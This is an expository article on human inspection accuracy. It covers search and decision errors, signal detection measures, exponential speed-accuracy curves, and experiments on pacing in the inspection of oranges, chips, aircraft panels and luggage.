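# Speed and accuracy in human inspection and checking

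## Inspection as search and decision, and how its errors are counted

Inspection means examining finished work to find what is wrong with it. A factory worker checks castings for cracks, a proofreader reads a page for misprints, a pharmacist compares a filled prescription with the doctor's order, and an airport screener studies the X-ray image of a bag. Each of them takes one item after another, spends some time on it, and either reports an error or lets it pass. All of them miss some errors. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the error rate of most inspection tasks at 20 to 30 per cent. Rates as low as one in a thousand occur mainly in very simple accept-or-reject judgements. Engineers who write inspection procedures for their own products often assume that the inspector will catch everything.

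Research on inspection began with mass production. Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, cited an estimate that 90 per cent of inspection in the United Kingdom depended on unaided people. Some of them rolled needles under their palms to feel whether they were straight. He saw the same kind of work in radar watching, in the reading of medical X-rays and cervical smears, and in physics laboratories where staff scanned photographs for particle tracks. Researchers have since applied the models of factory inspection to aircraft maintenance and baggage screening. Colin Drury, an industrial engineer at the University at Buffalo who helped develop those models, describes auditing as inspection applied to systems.

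### Search and decision

An inspector first searches the item by eye until something looks suspect or further searching no longer seems worthwhile. If something looks suspect, the inspector decides whether it is a fault, usually by comparing it with a standard. Inspection also includes steps such as setting up the task and recording the result, but Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, attribute most inspection errors to search and decision. Schorn, in *Modeling the Inspection Task*, divides the decision into recognising what the mark is ("that is a paint run") and then judging whether it is acceptable.

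An inspector can fail in search, by never looking at the defect, or in decision, by looking at a crack and taking it for a scratch, or the reverse. A customer who receives the cracked part cannot tell which kind of error let it through, and managers tend to blame both on carelessness. Schorn thinks this is usually unfair, and that inspectors who say they never saw a returned defect may well be right. Peters, Stone and colleagues, in *Better Than Hit or Miss*, fitted foundry inspectors with eye trackers and found that, on castings up to about 15 inches, the inspectors did not view 59 per cent of the surface well enough to judge it. That figure is based on an assumed field of useful vision 6 degrees wide, and assuming a wider field would lower it. On much larger castings at another foundry, inspectors covered 84 per cent of the surface, and 96 per cent after some basic training in scanning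 from left to right.

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) gives separate figures for search errors and decision errors. Twelve experienced airline inspectors each spent two days examining a Boeing 737 and a set of test panels with cracks of known length around the rivets. Analysts then reviewed video of the panel task rivet by rivet. They scored the search as having found nothing if the inspector moved straight on, and scored a decision as starting if he paused and shifted his flashlight or head for another view.

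The eleven inspectors with usable video located only 44 to 69 per cent of the cracks, and reported 44 to 100 per cent of those they located. An inspector's chance of detecting a crack is roughly the product of his two rates. Inspector 7 located 53 per cent and reported all of them, so his overall figure was 53 per cent. Inspector 2 located 49 per cent but dismissed more than half of those, so his overall figure was 20 per cent. Yet on the real aircraft he missed only one of the thirteen most obvious flaws. The Federal Aviation Administration attributes the difference to the cracks in the panels not looking the way he expected. If so, more time at the panels would not have helped him much.

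The video analysis may overstate search failures somewhat, because an inspector who saw a mark but dismissed it without pausing would be counted as never having found it.

In *Human and machine performance in an inspection task*, Drury and Sinclair (1983) gave 162 metal cylinders to human inspectors and then to a prototype inspection device. The device found most of the faults but was less consistent than the inspectors at separating acceptable faults from rejectable ones. Overall, the inspectors performed significantly better.

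### Misses, false alarms and escapes

Suppose a checker inspects 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. The checker detects 80 per cent of the defective items and rejects 2 per cent of the good ones.

| | Checker reports an error | Checker passes the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item has an error | 16 (hits) | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Item has no error | about 20 (false alarms) | about 960 | 980 |
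| Total | about 36 | about 964 | 1,000 |

The prevalence, written q, is the share of items that contain an error before anyone checks them, here 2 per cent. The detection probability, or hit rate, is the chance that the checker reports an error that is present: 16 out of 20. The miss rate is one minus that, or 20 per cent. A false alarm is a report of an error in an item that has none. The escape rate is the share of all checked items that leave the check with an undetected error, which is 4 in 1,000:

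escape rate = q × miss rate = 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004

The miss rate is easily confused with the escape rate, which also depends on how common defects are. If the factory improves until only 2 items in 1,000 are defective, and the checker still misses a fifth of them, the escape rate falls tenfold although the checking is no better. The checking would probably get worse, since people tend to miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. More than half of the rejected items in the example are good, even though the checker rejects only one good item in fifty, because so few items are defective.

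A miss rate is hard to measure because ordinary records contain only the errors that somebody found. Even in the aircraft study, 49 of the 64 flaws listed for the Boeing 737 are cracks that were included because at least one of the twelve inspectors reported them. Any crack that all twelve missed would be missing from that part of the list, so detection rates based on it overstate how well the inspectors did. The test panels avoid this problem because the experimenters knew where every crack was. Employers can do something similar with seeded errors, which they deliberately put into the work to measure how many the checker finds.

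### Sensitivity and criterion

A hit rate alone is a poor measure of skill, since a checker who rejected every item would score 100 per cent. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a checker's ability to tell good items from bad ones and their readiness to call an item bad.

A horizontal axis can show how strongly each item looks wrong to the checker. Good items form a bell-shaped hump towards the left, because most look fine and a few look odd. Defective items form a second hump further to the right. The humps overlap, since some good items look worse than some defective ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. The checker reports every item to the right of a cutoff on the axis and passes the rest. The miss rate is the share of the defective hump left of the cutoff, and the false alarm rate is the share of the good hump right of it.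 The cutoff's position, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is the criterion, c. A higher c means the checker wants more evidence before reporting an item.

If both humps are normal curves of equal width, the two numbers follow from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the checker in the example, H is 0.80 and F is 0.02, which gives a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of about 0.6. If the same checker moved the line to the midpoint, rejecting items on weaker evidence, d′ would not change, but the checker would catch between 18 and 19 of the 20 defects and reject about 72 good items instead of 20. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do.

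In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See tested 82 people who inspect parts for nuclear weapons. They rejected 85 per cent of the defective parts, a little above the industry average of 80 per cent, but also 35 per cent of the acceptable ones. Applying the formulas to these group averages gives a d′ of only about 1.4 and a c of about −0.3. These estimates are rough because they treat 82 people as one, but they suggest that the inspectors reached their hit rate largely by rejecting many parts. Accuracy also varied by type of defect, from roughly 10 per cent for some types to 90 per cent for others, according to preliminary observations from the experiment in See's *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014).

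Embrey's account of what influences each phase of inspection fits the picture well. Better lighting or magnification raises d′ by making defects easier to discriminate. The number of defects an inspector expects, and the costs of missing one or of rejecting good product, affect the decision and therefore c. The humps are given equal widths for convenience, but when Embrey fitted the theory to the inspection of particle photographs, the version with unequal widths described the data.

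A larger complication is that this picture holds only if the checker has looked at the defect. When search fails, the defective item looks just like a good one, and a lower criterion will catch it only by luck. A d′ computed from a whole check therefore mixes failures to look at a defect with failures to recognise it, so two checkers with the same d′ may need different kinds of help.

### Factors that affect inspectors

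Judi See, a human factors specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the research from the 1950s onwards in *Visual inspection* (2012). She and her colleagues later sorted the factors that affect inspection performance into five groups.

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Task | what kinds of defect occur, how common and conspicuous they are, and where they sit; how complex the task is; the standards for judging an item; pacing; automated aids and overlays; whether an item is inspected more than once |
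| Individual | age and gender; eyesight; visual lobe (the area around the point of gaze in which a person can detect a target); way of scanning; experience and time in the job; personality, aptitude and intelligence; biases |
| Environmental | light, heat and noise; layout of the workplace; hour of the day and length of the shift; the need to stay vigilant |
| Organizational | instructions; initial and repeat training; feedback on past work and feedforward (advance word of what to look for); rotation between jobs; incentives; backing from management |
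| Social | pressure from other people; working alone or being able to consult someone; communication |

The table does not rank the factors, and some look weak. Ghylin and colleagues tested 416 airport screeners and found that gender made no difference and that training had about fifty times the effect of age.

Individual differences are large and mostly unexplained. On the aircraft panels, eleven of the inspectors reached a 90 per cent detection rate at crack lengths between 0.16 and 0.36 inch, while the twelfth needed cracks of 0.91 inch. Ann Speed's team at Sandia has looked for aptitude tests that would identify good inspectors. Using data from more than 1,000 American airport screeners, it has found no test or group of tests that explains more than 4 per cent of the variance in accuracy at searching bags. See's review goes slightly too far in concluding that there is no defect every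 inspector detects, since all twelve aircraft inspectors reported a frame that a crack had broken in two. But only three of them reported another clearly visible crack about five inches above it.

### The speed-accuracy curve

See's table includes time only under "pacing", but Drury (1973), in *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy*, counted speed among the major determinants of accuracy and described seven studies that gave similar results regardless of the product. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, also describes the trade-off between speed and accuracy in the choices of insects, rodents and primates.

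A speed-accuracy curve plots detection probability against the time per item, t, for one checker on one task. It usually rises steeply and then gradually flattens. Ghylin and colleagues attribute the rise, which is roughly exponential, to search, because extra time gives the eyes more chances to land on the defect. They attribute the plateau to decision, because once the checker has looked everywhere, the remaining misses are defects that the checker saw but did not recognise. The height of the plateau is the detection ceiling, a. Inspector 2 reported 44 per cent of the panel cracks he located, so his ceiling on that task was probably near 0.44 (assuming the cracks he never located were no easier to recognise). See and colleagues warn that too much time per item leads to false alarms, which this curve does not show.

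A speed-accuracy curve must describe a single checker. On the aircraft panels, Inspector 7 took 30 minutes and found 69 of the 117 cracks, while Inspector 2 took 60 minutes and found 22. Across all twelve inspectors, time did not predict performance. This is not evidence that they could have worked faster without missing more cracks, because each inspector contributes one point from a different curve, and differences in skill can easily hide the effect of time. Training also moves the whole curve. In the airport study, screeners who had completed a computer-based training program took 5.7 seconds on average to detect a bomb, against 9.1 seconds for untrained screeners, and were far more accurate.

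Even for one person, the times that person chooses can mislead. The trained screeners spent 5.7 seconds on the bombs they detected and 8.9 seconds on the ones they missed. The misses took longer because a successful search stops when the bomb is found, whereas an unsuccessful one continues until the screener gives up, so the difference doesn't show that looking longer causes misses. To learn how an extra second affects detection, an experimenter has to set the time t and compare the same people at several values of it, or else fit a model that separates the time to find a defect from the time to give up looking.

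## How the chance of finding a defect grows with search time

The rising part of the speed-accuracy curve comes from search, and its shape depends on how people move their eyes. When a person looks over an object, their eyes jump from one point to the next and take in almost nothing during the jumps. The stops between jumps are called fixations. *The effect of the incidence of defect on orange inspection time* (Pasternak, Lidror and Engel, 1989) gives their average length as about a third of a second. Trained inspectors of computer chips can be quicker, with fixations that most often lasted about 200 milliseconds in *Studies of Visual Inspection* (Schoonard, Gould and Miller, 1973). About 4 per cent of their fixations lasted more than 600 milliseconds, apparently because the inspector had found something suspicious and was deciding what it was.

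During one fixation a person can detect a defect only within the visual lobe. The lobe has no sharp edge, so researchers conventionally draw its boundary where the person detects half of the targets, according to the Federal Aviation Administration. The lobe's size depends on the defect as well as the eyes, since people can see a large dark stain further from where they are looking than they can see a hairline crack.

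### Random search

Imagine an item with one defect, and a checker whose visual lobe covers one-twentieth of the item. Each fixation is equally likely to land anywhere on the item, including places the checker has already examined. Each fixation then has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the defect, and the chance of missing it n times in a row is (19/20)ⁿ. The detection probability after n fixations is

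P = 1 − (19/20)ⁿ

At 0.33 seconds per fixation, five seconds allow about 15 fixations, which gives a detection probability of 54 per cent.

A smooth curve is easier to work with. If the chance of success per fixation, p, is small, then (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn). If each fixation lasts d seconds, the number of fixations in time t is t/d. A search with chance p per fixation takes 1/p fixations on average, so the mean time to find the defect is d/p. This is the search time constant, τ:

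τ = d/p = 0.33 × 20 = 6.6 seconds

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

This formula gives a detection probability of 32 per cent after 2.5 seconds, 53 per cent after 5 seconds and 78 per cent after 10 seconds. (The 54 per cent above differs slightly because the smooth curve is an approximation.)

The value of τ determines the whole curve. A checker who spends exactly τ on each item finds 63 per cent of the defects. Finding 90 per cent takes 2.3 times τ, or about 15 seconds, and 95 per cent takes three times τ, or about 20 seconds. If 100 items each contain a defect, the checker finds 53 of the defects in the first five seconds per item, 25 in the next five, and 12 and 5 in the two five-second periods after that. Every fixation has the same chance of success, so the number found falls because fewer defects remain, not because the checker is getting tired or careless.

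A larger lobe should therefore help a checker whose time is fixed. The Federal Aviation Administration gave each of 24 aircraft technicians ten minutes per set to inspect four sets of cracked panels. It also timed them sorting cards, a task whose speed depends partly on peripheral vision. Faster sorters found more cracks, with a correlation of about 0.6. But among the twelve inspectors who examined the Boeing 737, faster sorters did worse on one task. The sorting times suggest that poor peripheral vision hurts performance mainly in extreme cases, and few of those twelve inspectors had very slow times.

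### Systematic search and imperfect memory

A checker who never looks at the same place twice needs only 20 fixations to cover the item, so the search is complete in 6.6 seconds. Until then the chance of detection rises linearly, P(t) = t/τ, reaching 38 per cent at 2.5 seconds and 76 per cent at 5 seconds. This assumes that the fixations cover the item without overlapping. If a quarter of each lobe fell on an area already searched, full coverage would take 8.8 seconds. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* (2007) derives the curves for systematic search with and without overlap, both for point defects and for defects with some length.

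Real search seems to lie between these two patterns. The chip inspectors seldom looked at the same part of a chip twice, but Schoonard and colleagues found no consistent order in their fixations. Some of the aircraft inspectors could describe their search pattern, and worked through the fuselage one bay at a time but skipped around within each bay. When an obvious flaw caught their attention, they stopped to mark and describe it, then forgot where they had been in the search.

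In the variable-memory model, this depends on how much the checker remembers. In a simple version, let m be the share of already examined places that the checker remembers and avoids at any moment. When the checker has covered a share x of the item, the chance that the next fixation lands on an unexamined place is (1 − x)/(1 − mx). The search is random when the checker remembers nothing (m = 0) and systematic when the checker remembers everything (m = 1), because every fixation then lands on an unexamined place. The table compares these two cases with a checker who remembers half of the examined places.

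| Time per item | Random search | Half of the places remembered | Systematic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 32% | 34% | 38% |
| 5 s | 53% | 60% | 76% |
| 6.6 s | 63% | 72% | 100% |
| 10 s | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| 20 s | 95% | 99% | 100% |

At 2.5 seconds the three patterns give nearly the same result, because a checker who has made only seven or eight fixations has had little chance to look at the same spot twice. Memory matters most around 6 or 7 seconds, when a systematic search is just finishing and a random one has still missed more than a third of the defects. This suggests that training in scanning order will help people who have enough time to cover the item, and will help much less when people are badly rushed.

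Researchers mostly use the exponential curve anyway. Pasternak and colleagues thought it a good approximation even for a search that is partly systematic, and it needs only one number. A more serious worry is that τ may change with the pace. The Federal Aviation Administration cites research in which people with little time stopped moving their eyes from target to target and tried to take in a wider area instead. In that case, a τ measured at a comfortable pace may not predict what happens at a much faster one.

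### The detection ceiling

So far, enough time would find every defect. With a detection ceiling of a, the curve becomes

P(t) = a(1 − e^(−t/τ))

With a ceiling of 0.8 and the same τ of 6.6 seconds, the checker detects 42 per cent of the defects in 5 seconds, 62 per cent in 10 seconds and 76 per cent in 20 seconds. Searching for longer than that can add only about 4 percentage points.

An employer who measures a checker at only one speed cannot tell whether the checker misses defects because of slow search (a high τ) or poor recognition (a low a), and so cannot predict how the checker will do at other speeds. Suppose two checkers both detect 53 per cent of defects at 5 seconds per item. One has a τ of 6.6 seconds and an a of 1. The other searches faster, with a τ of 1.5 seconds, but recognises only 55 per cent of defects. At 10 seconds per item, the slow searcher detects 78 per cent and the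 fast one 55 per cent. At 2.5 seconds, the slow searcher detects 32 per cent and the fast one 45 per cent.

Dosher, Han and Lu, in *Parallel Processing in Visual Search Asymmetry*, make the same point about laboratory experiments. They drew four quite different pairs of curves through the same two measurements of speed and accuracy. They recommend measuring accuracy at five or more different times. Their curves have a third parameter, the intercept, which is the time that passes before accuracy begins to rise at all. If we call it t₀, the formula for times longer than t₀ is

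P(t) = a(1 − e^(−(t − t₀)/τ))

In their own experiments, Dosher and colleagues had people look for a C among Os, or an O among Cs, in displays that lasted a tenth of a second or less, which was too short for eye movements. They still describe the growth of accuracy with the same kind of exponential curve. So a good exponential fit is weak evidence that a person's gaze wanders at random, because processes that don't involve eye movements can produce the same shape.

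### Several kinds of defect in one item

Most inspectors look for several kinds of defect at once, and each kind has its own τ and a. Suppose the lobe for a hairline crack covers one-twentieth of the item and the lobe for a stain covers one-fifth. Then τ is 6.6 seconds for the crack and about 1.65 seconds for the stain. In 2.5 seconds a checker finds 78 per cent of the stains and 32 per cent of the cracks. If the two are equally common, the average is 55 per cent, and someone who sees only that figure can't tell that the checker misses most of the cracks.

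The average curve also has a different shape from the curve for stains or the curve for cracks. It rises steeply while the checker is finding stains, then slowly while the checker is finding cracks. A single exponential fitted to the early part would underestimate how long it takes to find the cracks.

If an item has both a stain and a crack, and either is enough to reject it, the chance of missing both is the product of the separate chances. The rates 1/τ therefore add, giving a combined τ of about 1.3 seconds, so an item with many faults is easier to reject. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) includes multiple fault types in a calculation that weighs the cost of time against the cost of errors.

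Looking for cracks probably slows the search for stains to some extent, and this arithmetic does not account for that. *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection* (Schlegel and Beneke, 1986) found that people performed better when they searched for one type of flaw than when they searched for three. Some laboratory studies reviewed by the Federal Aviation Administration found no such drop in performance after extensive training, so experienced inspectors may be less affected.

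### Two ways to measure the curve

Measuring a speed-accuracy curve by setting several fixed search times takes many items and sessions. The alternative is search to completion, in which every item contains a defect and the person searches until they find it. If 53 per cent of the searches end within five seconds, the detection probability at five seconds is 53 per cent. The same calculation at other times gives the rest of the curve from the same set of searches.

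Twelve practised people did a computer-generated search task using both methods, and only one of fifteen comparisons between them showed a significant difference. This is encouraging for measuring τ with little effort. But search to completion works only if people eventually find and recognise the defect, so it is a poor way to measure a ceiling on detection. It also can't measure false alarms, since every item has a defect.

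### Oranges in a packing house

In *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy*, Drury claimed only that theoretical models of inspection partly account for the results of his seven studies. Pasternak and colleagues' experiment with oranges shows in more detail how well an exponential curve fits ordinary factory work.

Four experienced women sorted oranges in an Israeli packing house without knowing that a test was going on. The experimenters had marked the good, slightly defective and seriously defective oranges with dyes visible only under ultraviolet light, so they could count afterwards what the inspectors had let through. The experimenters ran 188 tests of 1,000 oranges each. They kept the roller table at a constant speed and varied the inspection time per orange by changing how densely the table was loaded.

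| Time per orange | Serious defects rejected | Predicted by the fitted curve | Slight defects rejected | Predicted by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 46% | 43% | 14% | 13% |
| 0.41 s | 59% | 56% | 21% | 20% |
| 0.58 s | 60% | 64% | 25% | 26% |
| 0.83 s | 72% | 74% | 38% | 34% |

The fit is good for data from workers on a real line. Converted to seconds, the fitted τ is about 0.8 per orange for serious defects and 2.2 for slight ones, so an inspector needs almost three times as long to make the same progress on slight defects as on serious ones.

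This matters when the mix of defects changes. Pasternak and colleagues consider a batch in which 25 per cent of the oranges have serious defects and 5 per cent have slight ones. Bringing the escape rate down to 10 per cent takes about 13 minutes per 1,000 oranges. If the two percentages were swapped, the same equation would give about 34 minutes, although the total number of defective oranges is the same. The 34-minute figure is only a rough guide because it is far outside the range of times they tested. They had this problem in mind because inspectors see mostly slight defects when a machine has already removed the worst fruit.

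The experiment is weaker as evidence for the explanation based on fixations. At the fastest speed each orange got less time than a single average fixation, so the inspectors must have been taking in several oranges at a glance as they searched a moving field of fruit, rather than looking at one orange many times. The fitted curve for serious defects also does not start at zero. Taken literally, it implies that inspectors would reject 24 per cent of the seriously defective oranges with no time to look at them. One possible explanation is that the serious defects were a mixture, with some so obvious that inspectors found them almost at once. The true curve would then rise very fast at first, but the experiment did not include viewing times short enough to show this.

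The equation also has no ceiling, so it implies that inspectors given enough time would reject every defective orange. The experiment could not test this because its longest time was 0.83 seconds.

### Chip inspectors at five speeds

Schoonard and colleagues studied women who inspected integrated circuit chips through microscopes at IBM. The chips worked electrically, but some had visible flaws, such as damage to the surface or a missing drop of solder. In one experiment, nine inspectors worked at their normal speed, a few seconds per chip. About 18 per cent of the chips were defective. The inspectors accepted 23 per cent of the defective chips and rejected 2 per cent of the good ones.

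The same nine inspectors then worked at four other speeds, taking between half and three times their normal time per chip. A pair of moving pointers showed each inspector whether she was keeping to the required speed.

| Time per chip, relative to normal | All defects missed | Too little clearance at the edge, missed | Touching or narrowed features, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.6% | 5.0% | 86.4% |
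| 1 | 23.2% | 6.4% | 56.0% |
| 1.5 | 16.5% | 3.4% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 18.0% | 2.9% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 4.6% | 42.6% |

The miss rate varied less than twofold across a sixfold range of speeds. Inspectors missed noticeably fewer defects when they took 1.5 times the normal time instead of the normal time, but the differences among the three slowest speeds were not significant. They rejected about the same share of good chips at every speed. Schoonard and colleagues concluded that slowing down would not improve inspection dramatically, and that better training, procedures and optics were more promising.

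The overall figures are averages across types of defect with very different curves. Inspectors found about 95 per cent of the clearance defects even at double speed, so the curve for these had already flattened out. They found only 14 per cent of the touching or narrowed features at double speed and 44 per cent at normal speed, so doubling the time more than tripled the detection rate. A curve of the form a(1 − e^(−t/τ)) cannot fit this increase, because it is steepest at the start and doubling the time can at most double the detection probability. The curve for these defects needs the intercept t₀. Perhaps hurried inspectors look first at the more obvious defects and run out of time before they get to the subtle ones. If so, the average miss rate badly understates how many more of the hardest defects inspectors miss when they rush.

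It is less clear why the inspectors still missed over 40 per cent of these features when given three times the normal time. Schoonard and colleagues thought that the features were hard to detect but required little judgement once detected, so poor decisions are unlikely to have set the limit. Many of the features may simply have been too faint. When five of the inspectors used a viewing screen with lower resolution than the microscope, they missed more than three-quarters of them at normal speed, although they were also new to the screen. The inspectors may also have used the extra time poorly, since they found the slow speeds tedious.

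The inspectors' consistency also suggests a real ceiling. When the same inspector saw the same chips again at the same speed, she made the same decision on 97 per cent of them. Had her errors fallen on chips at random, the figure would have been only about 90 per cent, so she was mostly missing the same chips both times. Some of the missed chips were disputable. When the experimenters left out 27 chips they had judged borderline, from a total of 990, the miss rate at normal speed fell from 23 to 16.5 per cent. The ceiling therefore partly reflects where the experimenters drew the line between good and bad.

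### Why the fastest inspectors can be the most accurate

In another experiment, Schoonard and colleagues recorded inspectors' eye movements as they judged slides of chips. The two most accurate inspectors were also the two fastest, and the most accurate had the least experience. These two took about 2.6 seconds per chip and misclassified 10 and 12 per cent of the slides, while the two least accurate took about 4.0 seconds and misclassified 15 and 16 per cent. The fast inspectors' fixations lasted about as long as the others', but they made about 9 per chip, compared with about 15 for the others.

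Only five inspectors had usable data, so this may be luck. Even if it holds generally, each person could still face a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Suppose one checker has a τ of 3.3 seconds, because she has a wide visual lobe or knows where to look, and another has a τ of 6.6 seconds. If the first spends 2.7 seconds on each item, she finds 56 per cent of the defects. If the second spends 4.4 seconds, he finds 49 per cent. The first checker is both faster and more accurate, but she would find only 34 per cent if she spent half as long on each item.

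The five-speed experiment is the better test because it compared each inspector with herself. All nine tended to miss more defects when they had less time.

Differences between inspectors could have hidden a trade-off on the aircraft panels in the same way. Inspector 5 spent 95 minutes on the panels and Inspector 10 spent 15, but both reached a 90 per cent detection rate at almost the same crack length (0.28 and 0.29 inch). In *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance*, 42 inspectors examined six areas of a Boeing 737, and again both their times and their detections varied widely. The Flight Safety Foundation (1996) reports that Thackray found no relationship between speed and accuracy in simulated inspections.

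Comparisons between people can also make time look more useful than it is. As part of another task in the aircraft study, eleven inspectors checked 98 tie-clips, small parts inside the top of the fuselage, and found between 12 and 21 of the 24 that were cracked. The number they found was only weakly related to their time on that task (a rank correlation of 0.44, which could be chance), but strongly related to their average time over all the tasks (0.77). The stronger correlation could reflect recent experience rather than patience, since the three who found the most cracked tie-clips had also inspected this type of aircraft most recently. Finding more flaws would also have made an inspector slower, because each reported flaw added about 25 seconds.

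*The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* (1994) addresses a similar puzzle about whole factories, where improvements in quality often also bring higher output, even though a person who works faster on a given task should make more errors. Both can be true because they involve different kinds of change. Telling an inspector to hurry moves her along her existing curve. Giving her a sharper microscope or teaching her where defects occur can lower τ or raise a, so she may miss fewer defects in less time.

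## Machine-paced and self-paced inspection

In self-paced inspection, the inspector decides when to move on, so she may pass one item after three seconds and study the next for twenty. In machine-paced inspection, a conveyor, timer or queue fixes the time for every item. Two inspectors who search equally well and average ten seconds per item can therefore find different numbers of defects if one is self-paced and the other is machine-paced.

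### What a fixed time window prevents

In random search, some defects take much longer to find than others by chance. With a τ of 6.6 seconds, a ten-second window would cut off the 22 per cent of searches that take longer than that. This matters most when the inspector has just noticed something odd and needs another second to judge it.

A fixed window also wastes the time left over after an early find. Suppose half of the items contain a defect, and an inspector with a fixed five seconds for each item finds 53 per cent of the defects. If she could move on as soon as she found one, she could search the other items for up to six seconds in the same total time, and would find 60 per cent. If only 2 per cent of the items are defective, moving on early saves almost no time, and she still finds about 53 per cent.

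The inspector can gain more by moving time from easy items to hard ones. Suppose half the items are easy, with a τ of 1 second, and half are hard, with a τ of 20 seconds. Defects are equally common in both, and she has an average of 10 seconds per item.

| Time on easy and hard items | Easy defects found | Hard defects found | All defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s and 10 s | 100% | 39% | 70% |
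| 3.8 s and 16.2 s | 98% | 56% | 77% |
| 16.2 s and 3.8 s | 100% | 17% | 59% |

After 3.8 seconds on an easy item there is almost nothing left to find, so the remaining 6.2 seconds are more useful on a hard one. The split is best when an extra second would raise the detection probability by the same amount for either kind of item, here about 2.2 percentage points.

This assumes that the inspector can tell the two kinds apart before she has spent much time on them. The last row of the table shows what happens if she always mistakes each kind for the other. To match the fixed window, she has to sort them correctly about 61 per cent of the time. Varying the time also reduces the number of defects found when all the items are alike. With a τ of 6.6 seconds, an inspector who spends 2.5 seconds on half of the items and 7.5 seconds on the rest finds 50 per cent of the defects, against 53 per cent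 if she spends five seconds on each.

Choosing how long to spend on each item also helps less when inspectors are in a hurry. With an average of 2 seconds per item, the best split is about 3 seconds on easy items and 1 second on hard ones, which raises detection only from 48 to 50 per cent. Below an average of 1.5 seconds, inspectors would find the most defects by skipping the hard items.

### Experiments on pacing

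Schlegel and Beneke compared machine-paced and self-paced inspection using twelve psychology students, six in each group. Each display showed a cross made of the letter I, set among a hundred zeros and framed by plus signs. In a defective display, the cross was one position to the side, had an extra I on its vertical arm, or had a T in place of one I. About half the displays were defective, each with only one flaw.

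Each student judged four sets of 72 displays, looking for one type of flaw in two sets and all three types in the other two. The machine-paced group saw each display for half a second in some sets and one second in others. The self-paced group took as long as they liked, with instructions that stressed either speed or accuracy.

| Condition | One flaw type: correct | Time taken | Three flaw types: correct | Time taken |
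|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-paced, 0.5 s | 88% | – | 83% | – |
| Machine-paced, 1 s | 95% | – | 86% | – |
| Self-paced, speed stressed | 96% | 0.76 s | 90% | 1.04 s |
| Self-paced, accuracy stressed | 96% | 0.93 s | 94% | 1.68 s |

These figures count correct answers on good displays as well as defective ones, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. In the machine-paced group, both the longer viewing time and the single type of flaw improved accuracy significantly. The self-paced group averaged 94 per cent, against 90 per cent for the machine-paced group at one second, but the difference was not significant. With only six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of that size.

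The type of instruction made no significant difference to either accuracy or response time. But students took 1.31 seconds on average when the instructions stressed accuracy and 0.90 seconds when they stressed speed, so again the groups may simply have been too small. (The text of the paper gives the higher accuracy to the speed instruction, while its table gives it to the accuracy instruction.)

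The self-paced students spent longer on the harder task, as the example of easy and hard items suggests they should. When they had to look for three types of flaw instead of one, their average time rose from 0.84 to 1.36 seconds and their accuracy fell from 96 to 92 per cent. The machine-paced students could not slow down, and at one second their accuracy fell from 95 to 86 per cent. The two groups' times are not strictly comparable, because the self-paced times include deciding and pressing a key, whereas the machine-paced students could answer after the display had gone.

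Schlegel and Beneke describe an earlier experiment, McFarling and Heimstra's *Pacing, Product Complexity, and Task Perception in Simulated Inspection* (1975), in which people inspected 255 slides of printed circuits. Half worked at a machine's pace for 52 minutes, or about 12 seconds per slide. The others set their own pace but were asked to try to finish in the same time. The self-paced inspectors detected more defects and rated the task "less uncomfortable", though some of their advantage may have come from taking extra time. Pacing might also matter because the time that suits a simple circuit may be too short for a complex one.

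Eskew and Riche (1982), in *Pacing and Locus of Control in Quality Control Inspection*, used a yoked control to give self-paced and machine-paced inspectors the same time for every item. Self-paced inspectors scanned electrical schematics for defects and could press a button to delay the next schematic. Each machine-paced inspector saw the schematics with the timing that a self-paced partner had chosen.

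The effect of pacing on the criterion depended on personality. Eskew and Riche used a questionnaire on locus of control to separate "internals", who believe that events depend mainly on their own actions, from "externals", who attribute them to luck or other people. Internals had a higher criterion than externals and made fewer false alarms when inspection was self-paced, but the reverse was true when it was machine-paced. A change of pacing can therefore alter how many items an inspector rejects without changing how well she tells good items from bad.

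Schlegel and Beneke cite this experiment as evidence that control over the pace in itself improves performance. Eskew and Riche's abstract reports only the results for criterion and false alarms. Even a clear advantage for the self-paced partner would not prove that the feeling of control was responsible, because she can pause when she is unsure, while the other inspector gets the extra time whether or not he needs it at that moment.

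A more recent experiment shows which searches a short time limit affects most. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave novices either 5 or 10 seconds to look for a gun or knife in an X-ray image of a bag. After a glimpse of the whole image, participants could see only about one-sixteenth of it at a time, through a rectangle they moved with a mouse. This let the experimenters record how much of each bag participants had searched.

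In the final sample of 45 people, those given 10 seconds per bag detected weapons better than those given 5. The 5-second limit also reduced the area people searched in bags without a weapon, as expected, because searches that find nothing last longest. Both groups could answer early, but the next bag then appeared with its own full countdown, so nobody could carry time saved on an easy bag over to a difficult one.

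Looser pacing does not always improve accuracy. In *The effects of pacing on complex decision-making inspection performance* (1986), twelve trained people sorted a simulated product into four quality categories under six conditions that varied in the speed and rigidity of the pacing. Their accuracy stayed the same, and only heart rate variability, an index of mental effort, differed between conditions. They may have stayed accurate by trying harder, which they might not manage for a whole shift. Or even the tightest condition may have left them enough time, in which case a machine's pace does no harm.

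### The fall in detection over a watch

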